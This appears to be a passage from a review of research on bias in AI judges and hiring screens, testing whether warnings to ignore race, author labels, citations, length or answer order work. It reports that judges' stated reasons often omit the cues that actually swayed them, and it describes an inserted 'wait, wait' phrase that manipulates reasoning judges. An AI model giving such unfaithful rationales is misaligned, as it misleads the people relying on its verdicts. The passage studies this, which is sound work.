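Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. Mistral's 11.6-point gap with Meta's description became a 0.6-point gap in favour of white candidates. The edit also worked for the college affiliations, even though the directions came from texts unrelated to colleges. It usually reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B, the largest drop.

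The edit also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's description and the first instruction, Gemma-3 12B accepted 43% of white candidates and 56% of Black candidates. After the edit, it accepted 72% and 73%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in the overall rate mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a preference for one group probably wouldn't raise both rates this much by itself. They did not test résumés with no sign of race or gender, so the study can't show whether the model's blinded judgment is closer to the rates before the edit or after it.

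### The direction of bias in newer models

A warning against bias works best if the model errs in the direction the warning suggests, but the direction of models' errors has changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The 24,024 pairs were for real job postings, and the models were given no instruction about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment had found among American employers. No later model significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to significantly favour men.

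The most recent OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race (0.14 points in favour of Black names) or gender (0.11 points in favour of men). On this test, an instruction to ignore race would have no significant gap to remove and could only do harm. The result may not carry over to real hiring, because the prompts gave the firm, job title, location and date but didn't describe the company. Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap with similarly simple prompts.

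*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. Across six models, all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The paper suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, and says that comparing models before and after that training would be a clean test.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, made a similar comparison with ten pairs of models, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. The fully trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. All three effects were much smaller before the later training, and the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about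 fivefold with it.

This is good evidence that the later training matters, but weaker evidence that it taught the models to favour particular groups. Before that training, the models barely responded to candidates' qualifications either, and afterwards they gave qualifications three to five times as much weight. A model that answers almost at random will show little bias, so some of the increase in bias comes from the models starting to respond to the content of the applications. The penalty for disability is harder to explain this way, since it goes in the opposite direction from the other two effects. The study found that one model's training data contained less material supporting the equality of disabled people than of women or racial minorities.

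These results show that warning a model about discrimination is risky. A reader who takes discrimination to mean favouring white men will correct toward women and minorities, as mock jurors did in Lawrence and colleagues' study, where a judge's instructions moved their verdicts toward Black plaintiffs. A model that already favours these groups would move further from its blinded judgment. Both models in Christian and Mazor's study favoured Black people from the start, and no instruction removed the preference.

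None of the 2026 audits tested an instruction, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are older than the newest models in those audits. We don't yet know whether current models are better at ignoring race and gender when asked to. A fairly simple experiment could answer this by testing all four combinations of the cue and the instruction, each present or absent, with enough detail in the prompt for a gap to appear.

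### Labels on the author of an answer

Language model judges grade answers more often than they grade people, but an answer can come with a label describing its author. Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested how six judges respond to such labels. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and had to give a short reason for each verdict. Below each pair, the researchers described the two authors, for example as educated and uneducated, and then swapped the labels. They measured the labels' influence by how much the first answer's win rate changed after the swap.

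Education labels had some of the largest effects. On the stories, they changed this rate by 74 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and by 65 for Claude 3 Haiku. Judges also preferred older authors to younger ones, by 7 to 31 points, and human authors to language models, by 6 to 45 points. GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

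Some of this influence may be reasonable, because if two explanations of a scientific question look equally good, the one from an expert in the field is probably more likely to be right. Preferring a story because its author is educated is harder to defend, since the judge can read the whole story. The prompts didn't tell the judges to disregard the labels, so these experiments show how much influence such an instruction would have to overcome, but not whether it would work.

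Gender and ethnicity had much less effect. The shifts for gender ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men, and those for ethnicity from 3 points in favour of white authors to 8 in favour of Black authors. Marioriyad and colleagues call the judges effectively neutral. That may be too generous, because the shift is a net figure. If swapping the labels changes ten verdicts in each direction, the shift is zero. On the stories, five of the six judges leaned toward the Black author and none toward the white one. These shifts are small and could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction as those in the hiring studies.

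The judges' stated reasons did not reliably reflect these effects. The table compares how far some labels moved the verdicts with how often the judge mentioned those labels. A positive shift favours the educated, older or Black author.

| Judge and label | Shift, factual answers | Reasons that mention it | Shift, stories | Reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, education | 51 | 76% | 74 | 13% |
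| Claude 3 Haiku, education | 32 | 3% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B, age | 13 | 8% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ethnicity | −3 | 46% | 5 | 4% |

Qwen3-235B mentioned education much less often on the stories, where the label influenced it more. It mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its reasons on the factual questions, where that label made almost no difference. So whether a judge mentions a label doesn't show whether the label influenced it. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, labels for the source and date of an answer moved the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by up to 30 points, but neither judge ever gave a label as a reason (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025, *The Silent Judge*).

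An instruction to ignore a cue probably makes a judge's explanation even less informative, because it also gives the judge a reason not to mention the cue. Karvonen and Marks gave all their models such an instruction. In the tests with significant gaps, they searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4, using its longer reasoning, had changed its decision when the name changed, and again found no references to race or gender in its reasoning.

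In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 read the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times it noted about twenty years of experience, a military background and a format that could be more polished. It recommended an interview for Williams "despite some format issues" but rejected Baker partly because of his résumé's outdated format. Each explanation looks like an ordinary assessment on its own, so a reader would notice the problem only by changing the name and asking again.

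## Telling judges to ignore length, formatting, claims of authority and order

Many of the cues that sway a judge are in the answer itself, such as its length, its layout and the sources it cites. Yin and colleagues ran the broadest test of warnings against these cues, giving three judges 500 items for each of seven biases. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They tested each judge with a standard prompt and then with a bias-aware one.

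In six of the seven sets, the cue always favours the wrong answer. For authority, the researchers had another model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and make the right ones casual or hesitant. For confidence, the wrong answers are worded confidently and the right ones tentatively. For formatting, the wrong solution to a maths problem has headings and typeset equations, and the right one is plain text.

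The other sets come from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, by Yang, Bao and colleagues. In the length set, the right answer is only a final number, while the wrong one includes the working. In the majority opinion set, the prompt states that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer. In the tone set, the wrong answers are cheerful and the right one sounds sad or frustrated. The test for order measures how often a judge gives the same verdict after the two answers are swapped.

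Most of the warnings name the bias, state that the cue is not evidence of quality, and forbid overcorrecting. The length warning tells the judge not to favour an answer for showing more work or penalize one for being short. The authority warning tells it not to mark an answer down for "lacking citations or sounding unsure". The table gives each judge's score, in percent, with the standard prompt and then with the warning.

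| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident phrasing | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 → 96.8 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 95.8 |
| Cheerful tone | 86.4 → 90.8 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 78.9 → 81.2 |
| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 94.4 | 76.4 → 75.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
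| Order (same verdict after a swap) | 87.4 → 85.6 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 83.7 → 86.4 |

Across the whole table, thirteen scores rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. Yin and colleagues call the improvements consistent, which is true for invented citations, but five of the six scores for length and formatting fell.

The five falls, of two to five items out of 500, are too small to distinguish from chance. Even if only five verdicts had changed, all for the worse, five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. The gains on citations are far larger, at 58, 59 and 119 items. For the changes in between, suppose a warning changes 30 of the 500 verdicts, some for the better and some for the worse. The net change then has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. By that standard, the gains of 3.6 points on confident phrasing are probably real, but a gain of 1 or 2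 points could be chance.

### Why the warning about length did nothing

A judge that already scores 97% has little room to improve, which could explain the results for formatting. Gemma had room to improve on length, where it got nearly a quarter of the items wrong, but the warning did not help.

Perhaps judges make these mistakes mainly because they haven't solved the problem, rather than because they prefer long answers. When the right answer is a bare number, a judge has to work out the problem itself to know that the number is right. The wrong answer comes with plausible-looking steps, and a judge that hasn't solved the problem may pick it because showing steps is usually some evidence of care. An instruction to ignore length doesn't show the judge which answer is right.

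Yang and colleagues found a similar result with an older judge, Llama-3.1-70B. A prompt telling it to avoid the specific biases raised its accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.6% on the length set and from 65.6% to 66.4% on majority opinion.

The direction of the length bias may also differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges. Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini models preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, so a warning against favouring long answers describes the opposite of its bias.

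In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time, although the study's standard pairwise prompt included an instruction not to let answer length influence the judgment.

### When the cue always marks the wrong answer

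The large gains on invented citations have a more serious problem, because a judge can also score well on this test by penalizing citations. The warning about authority tells the judge that a casual answer may be correct, and the casual answer is always correct in this set.

Without a blinded baseline, we can't tell how much of the influence the warning removed. The warning raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%. If Gemma would get 80% of these items right when neither answer had been rewritten, the share of the influence left after the warning would be (74.8 − 80) ÷ (51.0 − 80), or 0.18. If it would get only 70% right, the share would be −0.25, which would mean that Gemma overcorrected and happened to score higher as a result.

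Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, and they did report the judges' accuracy without the cue. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, and two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller R1-70b. The cue was a claim that the majority, or an authority, backed a wrong answer. One set of items contained pairs of answers that people had ranked, and the other contained multiple-choice chemistry questions.

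They tried three remedies. The first was a warning about several biases at once, with lines such as "Don't just trust something because an expert said it." The second was a general request that the judge check itself for bias, and the third was a set of five worked examples. The table gives the average accuracy of the five judges, in percent.

| Cue and items | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-check | Cue and examples |
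|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, ranked pairs | 64 | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| Majority, chemistry | 50 | 50 | 48 | 58 | 54 |
| Authority, ranked pairs | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 78 |
| Authority, chemistry | 55 | 39 | 53 | 55 | 51 |

In the two rows where the cue substantially lowered average accuracy, the warning brought accuracy back to about its level without the cue. The share of influence left is −0.12 for the majority claim and 0.13 for authority. This is the best evidence that a warning can work on such cues, though it did not work on every judge. On the chemistry questions, the claim of authority cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 51% to 20%, and the warning raised it only to 24%.

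On the ranked pairs, a claim of authority had lowered the judges' accuracy by only 1 point, but the worked examples raised it by 14, so they did more than correct the bias. In the examples that the paper prints for authority and majority opinion, the professor and the majority are both wrong. The judges may have learned that such claims point to the wrong answer, which was true throughout this test but would not be true elsewhere.

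The examples may also have made the judges better in general. To test this, the researchers would have needed to give the examples to judges that saw no cue. The judges' average accuracy without any cue also varied from 63% to 71% across four separate experiments on the ranked pairs, so only the results with examples are clearly above that range.

The same paper reports that a claim of authority on the wrong answer sometimes made judges more accurate. On another set of ranked pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66% to 80%. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that the claim prompts the judge to check more carefully. But accuracy would also rise if the judge distrusted such claims and checked nothing.

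The way to tell these apart is to put the cue on right answers too, as Lukassen and colleagues did with invented citations. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) did the same with judges choosing the better of two computer programs. Without changing the programs, they added a note describing each one's author, always putting the flattering or distracting description on the first program. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one small judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on programs written to solve a stated problem.

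| Note about the first program's author | First program is right | Second program is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| Writes in a confident, constructive tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 |
| Gives a long, highly detailed response | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 |

The note about length raised accuracy from 44% to 72% when it was attached to the wrong program and halved accuracy when it was attached to the right one. On average, the note made almost no difference, because the judge was choosing based on the note and hardly using the code.

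This judge is an extreme case, since it did little better than chance even without a note. A slightly larger one, Qwen3-4B, shifted about 9 points each way in the same direction when told about the confident tone. To save money, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard tested their GPT judge only with the note on the right program. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 89% when the note called that program a refined version, but this can't show that it judged any better.

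These judges had been told to be impartial but not to ignore the notes, so the results are relevant to how to test an instruction, not to whether one works. The gains in Yin and colleagues' test show that the warning made judges favour cited answers less, but the judges may have gone too far and begun to penalise citations. Ruling that out would require repeating the test with citations on the right answers too. Zhao and colleagues also found that stricter warnings can turn correct choices between unequal answers into ties.

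### Asking the judge to criticize its own verdict

Besides warning the judge before its verdict, Yin and colleagues tried *self-debiasing*, in which the judge gives a verdict with the standard prompt, reasons step by step about whether a named bias influenced that verdict, and then decides again. They compared this with an outside critic, an eight-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained to read a verdict and explain whether it is biased. The table gives the average change from the standard prompt across the three judges, in percentage points.

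| Cue | Warning | Self-debiasing | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | +15.7 | +10.5 | +6.5 |
| Length | −0.1 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
| Formatting | −0.6 | +2.4 | −2.1 |
| Confident phrasing | +2.4 | +2.5 | −0.7 |
| Majority opinion | +2.5 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Cheerful tone | +2.2 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Order | +1.6 | +2.2 | −10.8 |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 scores and worked where the warning had failed. Gemma's accuracy on the length set rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. This fits the idea that its errors there came from the arithmetic, because the standard prompt forbids any explanation, while the critique lets the judge work through the problem.

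The extra reasoning wasn't all that mattered, though, because a critique about length helped more than a general one. When the researchers asked Claude whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, its accuracy on the length set rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when they named the bias. On citations, the general critique raised accuracy by 2 points and the specific one by 5.6. Yin and colleagues conclude that a general critique is nearly as effective as a specific one, but the overall gap is small mostly because Claude had little room to improve on the other sets. Giving Claude the definitions of all seven biases, without saying which one applied, worked almost as well as naming the right one for both length and citations.

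Naming the bias also brings back the problem of where the cue is placed. In six of these sets, whenever the judge makes a mistake, it has chosen the answer the cue favoured. A critic that objected whenever the judge chose the longer answer would be right every time.

On invented citations, self-debiasing did worse than the warning. Claude got 106 of these items wrong with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, compared with 28 for self-debiasing. The published totals imply that the warning also made three correct verdicts wrong and that self-debiasing introduced no new errors.

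In an example from Yin and colleagues, the question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. One answer is a hesitant statement that vaccines don't cause autism, and the other is that the paper documented a link. Claude chose the second. When it reviewed that choice, it noted that the paper was fraudulent but found no bias because the answer was more relevant to the question. This is a defensible reading of an awkward question. The critic's instructions may also have made it less likely to report bias, since they require "clear, specific evidence" and count ambiguous cases as unbiased.

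This study found no evidence that Claude goes easy on its own verdicts. Telling it that the verdict came from another model changed its final accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and differences of that size also appear between runs. For example, the paper gives Claude's consistency on order as 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6% in different places, after what seems to be the same self-debiasing procedure.

The outside critic lowered five of the nine scores for citations, confidence and formatting. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the critic's training, which covered only the other four biases. But its worst result was on order, one of those four, where Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

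Yang and colleagues' results suggest that their critic can do more than remove a bias. It raised the accuracy of a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.2% to 92.0% on the length set. But they also report that the judge was right on both the biased version of an item and the original, where the two answers had similar lengths, only 44.0% of the time. It therefore got at most 52% of the original items right, far below its new accuracy on the biased ones.

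The critic may have worked out the answers for the judge, since it comes from a reasoning model, or it may have learned that the shorter answer is always right. Yang and colleagues tested the second possibility by reversing the set so that the longer answer was always right. Accuracy fell to zero for a version of the critic trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased. The version trained to explain its judgments remained accurate, which favours the explanation that it worked out the answers.

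### Order

A judge loses nothing by disregarding order, but this is where the instruction has the weakest record.

Zheng and colleagues told their judges to "Avoid any position biases", but the verdicts still often changed when the answers were swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Almost all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75% of pairs, and whichever came second on none. Part of this bias was towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, although they had also told it not to favour certain names. Adding three examples of good judgments raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues were not sure whether the examples introduced new biases.

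The same sentence sometimes increased position bias in later models. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey's essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports tests of models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Across eight models, judges choosing between "Response A" and "Response B" picked the second about 61% of the time. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid any position biases raised the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, judges told to avoid the bias chose option A only 26.6% of the time.

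If the figures are reliable, the instruction backfired. The essay gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it pools models that may have reacted differently. A plausible explanation is that the judges corrected for the wrong bias. The instruction doesn't specify which position a judge favours, and much of the writing on the subject describes judges that favour the first answer, as those of 2023 did. A judge that corrects for that bias will move toward the second answer, which makes things worse if it already favoured the second. Correction theory predicts the same mistake in people who are wrong about their own bias. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happened here.

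Yin and colleagues' warning covers only a bias towards the first answer, and tells a judge that leans that way to reconsider the second. With the warning, consistency rose by 3.9 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2.7 for Gemma, and fell by 1.8 for Claude. The study doesn't report which answer each judge favoured, so we can't tell whether the two judges that improved had leaned towards the first. The published version of the warning also replaces the standard prompt's focus on correctness with new criteria, such as helpfulness and level of detail, which may partly explain the changes in consistency.

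For some judges the direction is clearly wrong. On one set of ranked pairs in Wang, Lou and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 was right 93% of the time when the better answer came second and 39% of the time when it came first. The study's own warning, to pay equal attention to every option, had no visible effect. Without it, the five judges averaged 50% accuracy on the chemistry questions when the right option came first and 42% when it came last. With it, they averaged 52% and 43%.

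Position bias may matter less than it used to. Soumik found that five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical. But those judges could declare a tie, while Padolsey's seem to have had to choose, and a judge forced to choose between equal answers could fall back on their position.

### Judges that reason before answering

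A model that reasons at length before its verdict has more opportunity to detect a cue and discount it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on and off. When the answers swapped places, reasoning raised the model's consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%. Consistency also rose from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse answer was padded, and from 86.6% to 91.8% for claims about majority opinion. Reasoning also made the model more accurate in general, and a judge that can identify the right answer is harder to sway.

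Reasoning seems to have given some protection against majority opinion, though far from enough, in experiments by Wang, Lou and colleagues, who conclude that it gives none. Their most striking example is DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy on one set of ranked pairs fell from 73% to 37% when the prompt stated that most people preferred the wrong answer. To judge whether reasoning helped, it is fairer to compare each model with the most closely related one that doesn't reason. Averaged over their four sets of ranked pairs, the statement lowered accuracy by about 21 points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 33 for DeepSeek-V3. It lowered accuracy by about 28 points for R1-70b and about 37 for Llama 3.3, the model from which R1-70b was made.

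There is little sign that reasoning models are better at obeying an instruction about a cue, which is different from being less influenced by the cue itself. With the warning about majority opinion, Llama 3.3 recovered nearly all the accuracy it had lost on the ranked pairs, while R1-70b recovered about 60%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both ended above their original accuracy. The paper says that asking a judge to check itself is particularly effective for reasoning models, but in three of its four tests with claims of majority or authority, the average gain was practically the same for reasoning and non-reasoning models. In the fourth, the gain was larger for reasoning models (12 points against 8).

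Reasoning models also have their own weakness. When Wang, Lou and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, DeepSeek's models became more likely to choose the second. The researchers suggest that the models treat whatever follows such a phrase as a considered conclusion. Prompt writers can only warn a judge about cues that someone has already noticed, and few would have thought of this one.

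### Judges of computer code

Code should be easier to judge fairly than prose, because a program either does its job or doesn't. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with programs in five languages. For each language, they took 200 problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and asked judges whether each program was correct. They then changed both the right and wrong programs in ways that don't affect what the programs do.

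Adding the comment "correct code" had the largest effect. In Python, it made Llama-3.1-70B more lenient. The model accepted 83.3% of correct programs, up from 49.0%, but caught only 58.1% of incorrect ones, down from 83.5%. A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, cutting GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Replacing variable names with long strings of random letters also made some judges more lenient.

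Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for the Python programs before judging them, which should direct its attention to what the code does. They did not test an instruction to ignore comments. With the test cases, the average shift caused by the six changes fell from 8.4 percentage points to 4.1 for wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 for right ones. Most of the improvement was in cases with misleading descriptions of the task. The comment "correct code" still raised the approval of right programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 without the test cases.

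The test cases also made the judge stricter with unaltered programs. It caught 69.7% of the incorrect ones, up from 63.5%, but recognized only 63.8% of the correct ones, down from 79.7%. Its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%.

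## When a strict instruction hides real differences in quality

A judge can stop rewarding citations by calling more ties, but when one answer really is better, a tie hides the difference. Most tests of warnings cannot detect this problem. In Yin and colleagues' citation pairs, for example, one answer is wrong, and a judge may still identify an outright error even if it can no longer distinguish smaller differences in quality.

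Zhao and colleagues designed a set of tests called TraceJudgeBench to look for it. They ran the full set on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and the most important part on two small open models.

### Three kinds of pair

The questions come mainly from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and FinQA, which requires calculations with figures from financial reports. In each pair of answers, one has citations or source labels and the other has neither.

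In the first kind of pair, the two answers have equivalent content. For example, one question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and give the same evidence, but one adds a block of citations repeating that evidence. The right verdict is a tie. There are 200 such pairs from each source.

In the second kind of pair, one answer is wrong. For example, the cited answer to the same question might be no. There are 150 of these pairs, and the researchers also reversed the roles so that the cited answer was correct.

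In the third kind, both answers reach the correct conclusion, but the cited one leaves out a supporting step, as in the question about the Black Seminoles. In the FinQA version, both answers give the same percentage, but only the plain one shows the division that produces it. There are 100 HotpotQA pairs and 50 FinQA pairs with these moderate differences. In another 100 "soft" pairs, the only difference is that the plain answer is slightly more specific.

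Two graduate students checked the HotpotQA moderate and soft pairs without knowing which answer the researchers expected to win. They both preferred the fuller answer in 91 of the 100 moderate pairs and agreed that the other nine were ties. In the soft pairs, they both preferred the more specific answer only once. For FinQA, two other annotators agreed on 49 of the 50 pairs, and a third settled the last one.

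This is good evidence that people can see the moderate differences, but weaker evidence that they would care about them unprompted, because the annotators had to say which answer had more complete support before they gave their preference.

### How strongly the judges favoured citations

With no warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version of equivalent HotpotQA answers 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Nearly all their other verdicts were ties. The figures for FinQA were similar, at 83.5%, 42.3% and 44.2%.

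To find out what the judges were responding to, Zhao and colleagues added parts of the citation block separately. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with only source titles added 58.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the full block in the same experiment. Claude did so 28.2% of the time with titles alone and 51.5% with the full block. Length doesn't explain the preference, because when the researchers padded one answer with filler instead, all three judges chose the shorter answer at least 92% of the time. The judges may still have a general length bias, since it is reasonable to mark down obvious filler.

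The explanation fits DeepSeek less well. Source titles alone swayed it only 9.5% of the time, slightly less than a citation layout with no information in it (12.2%), while the full block swayed it 46.8% of the time. Another experiment compared the outputs of two systems that differed only in their citations. DeepSeek chose the cited output in 4 of 400 comparisons, while GPT-5.5 chose it in 371. How much a judge favors citations evidently depends a good deal on how they are presented.

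### Five prompts

The researchers then gave the judges five prompts of increasing strictness:

| Prompt | Part of its wording |
|---|---|
| Plain preference | "If both candidates are equally good, choose Tie" |
| Mild warning | "do not prefer a response merely because it looks cited" |
| Ignore citations | "ignore citation formatting, source labels, evidence-block style" |
| Correctness first | "use genuinely task-relevant support completeness or reasoning specificity as a tiebreaker" |
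| Tie required | "Prefer a candidate only when it is more correct for the task" |

Strict prompting worked as intended. On the equivalent pairs, all three judges went from favouring citations to calling a tie every time. On the soft pairs, where the researchers had made the cited answer slightly worse, that answer's share of wins fell to 0% for all three judges, from 50.5% for GPT-5.5, 24.5% for DeepSeek and 10.0% for Claude.

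Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy on clear errors stayed at 93% or more, but the figures they give (97.7% for GPT-5.5, 98.0% for Claude and 93.0% for DeepSeek) come from a two-call method that strips out the citations before judging, not from the strictest prompt. A large drop in accuracy under that prompt would be surprising, since the prompt is an instruction to choose the more correct answer.

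The strict instruction hides real differences in quality between answers in the moderate pairs. The table gives the percentage of HotpotQA comparisons in which each judge picked the better answer. Almost all the other comparisons were ties.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
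| Mild warning | 100.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Ignore citations | 99.0 | 91.0 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| Correctness first | 99.0 | 71.5 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 43.0 |
| Tie required | 2.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 25.5 | 52.0 |

The last row is a stress test because its prompt tells the judge to declare a tie whenever both final answers are correct. GPT-5.5 was therefore following the instruction when it declared a tie 98% of the time, while Gemma was mostly failing to follow it when it picked a winner 52% of the time.

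The fourth row is more worrying, because the correctness-first prompt explicitly allows the judge to choose the answer with more complete support. Claude still tied in 28.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 21.0% and Gemma in 57.0%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, so this wording doesn't always cause the loss.

In the first row, where the prompt gave no warning, the judges picked the better answer almost every time, even though the weaker one had the citations. Their bias toward citations decided the verdict only when the answers differed little otherwise. On the moderate pairs, the stricter prompts had no bias to remove and could only make the verdicts worse.

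The mild warning may have been enough for the closer pairs too. It reduced wins for the cited answer on the soft pairs to 0% for GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek, so the stricter prompts gained nothing further on that measure. It also led to a drop of at most 3 points on the moderate pairs. Zhao and colleagues do not report how the mild warning performed on the equivalent pairs, where the bias was strongest, so a stricter prompt might have been useful there.

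### What the extra ties were like

The rates in the table are per comparison, and the judges compared each pair twice, once in each order. Ties look more common when counted by pair. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude called a tie at least once on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, and DeepSeek did so on 33.

Claude's 28.5% is 57 ties out of 200 comparisons. Those ties fell on 42 pairs, so it must have tied in both orders on 15 pairs and in only one order on 27. On those 27, it picked the better answer in the other order. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek tied in both orders on 9 pairs and in one order on 24. So on most of these pairs, the judge could identify the better answer but did so in only one order.

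The models' ties also had little to do with the annotators' ties. The annotators called nine pairs ties. Claude's 42 ties included five of those pairs, and DeepSeek's 33 also included five. A random choice of the same number of pairs would have included about four of the nine for Claude and three for DeepSeek.

The effect depends on the kind of difference as well as the judge. On FinQA, DeepSeek picked the better answer 88% to 95% of the time with the three milder prompts but only 46% with the correctness-first prompt. Claude, whose accuracy had dropped so much on HotpotQA, still scored 94% on FinQA with that prompt. A reworded version of that prompt gave 91% and no ties. When the researchers told Claude to call a tie whenever the final answers matched, it did so every time. The most important part of the wording seems to be whether it lets more complete reasoning break a tie, though DeepSeek's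 result shows that allowing this is not always enough.

In all the moderate pairs, the weaker answer has the citations, so these pairs can't show whether a judge overcorrects, as some mock jurors do. If the better answer had the citations, a strict prompt might do more harm, because the judge could mistake the extra support for the kind of display it was told to ignore.

### How two prompts can look equally good

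Testing only equivalent pairs is not enough. Suppose a developer tries two prompts on 100 equivalent pairs and 100 moderate ones.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs: cited wins, plain wins, ties | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Moderate pairs: better wins, worse wins, ties | 90, 2, 8 | 55, 0, 45 |
| Resolution | 88 points | 55 points |

The prompts give indistinguishable results on the equivalent pairs. A developer who also counted how often the worse answer won would prefer prompt B, where it never did.

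Suppose the developer uses the judge to compare a new version of a chatbot with the old one. The new version is moderately better on 40 of 100 questions and the same on the other 60. With prompt A, it wins about 36 questions and loses about 1, a lead of 35. With prompt B, it wins 22 and loses none. The new version comes out ahead either way, but its lead is more than a third smaller with prompt B.

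That might not matter much if the ties were random, but they are more harmful if they fall on one kind of improvement. If prompt B makes the judge declare a tie whenever the only difference is a missing step in the reasoning, a team that made its chatbot explain itself better will see no progress in the results.

### When a tie is right

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a tie. A tie is correct when the answers are equivalent. It is probably a fair expression of doubt on the soft pairs, since at least one annotator also chose a tie on 96% of them. It is a failure on the moderate pairs, because people can see which answer is better.

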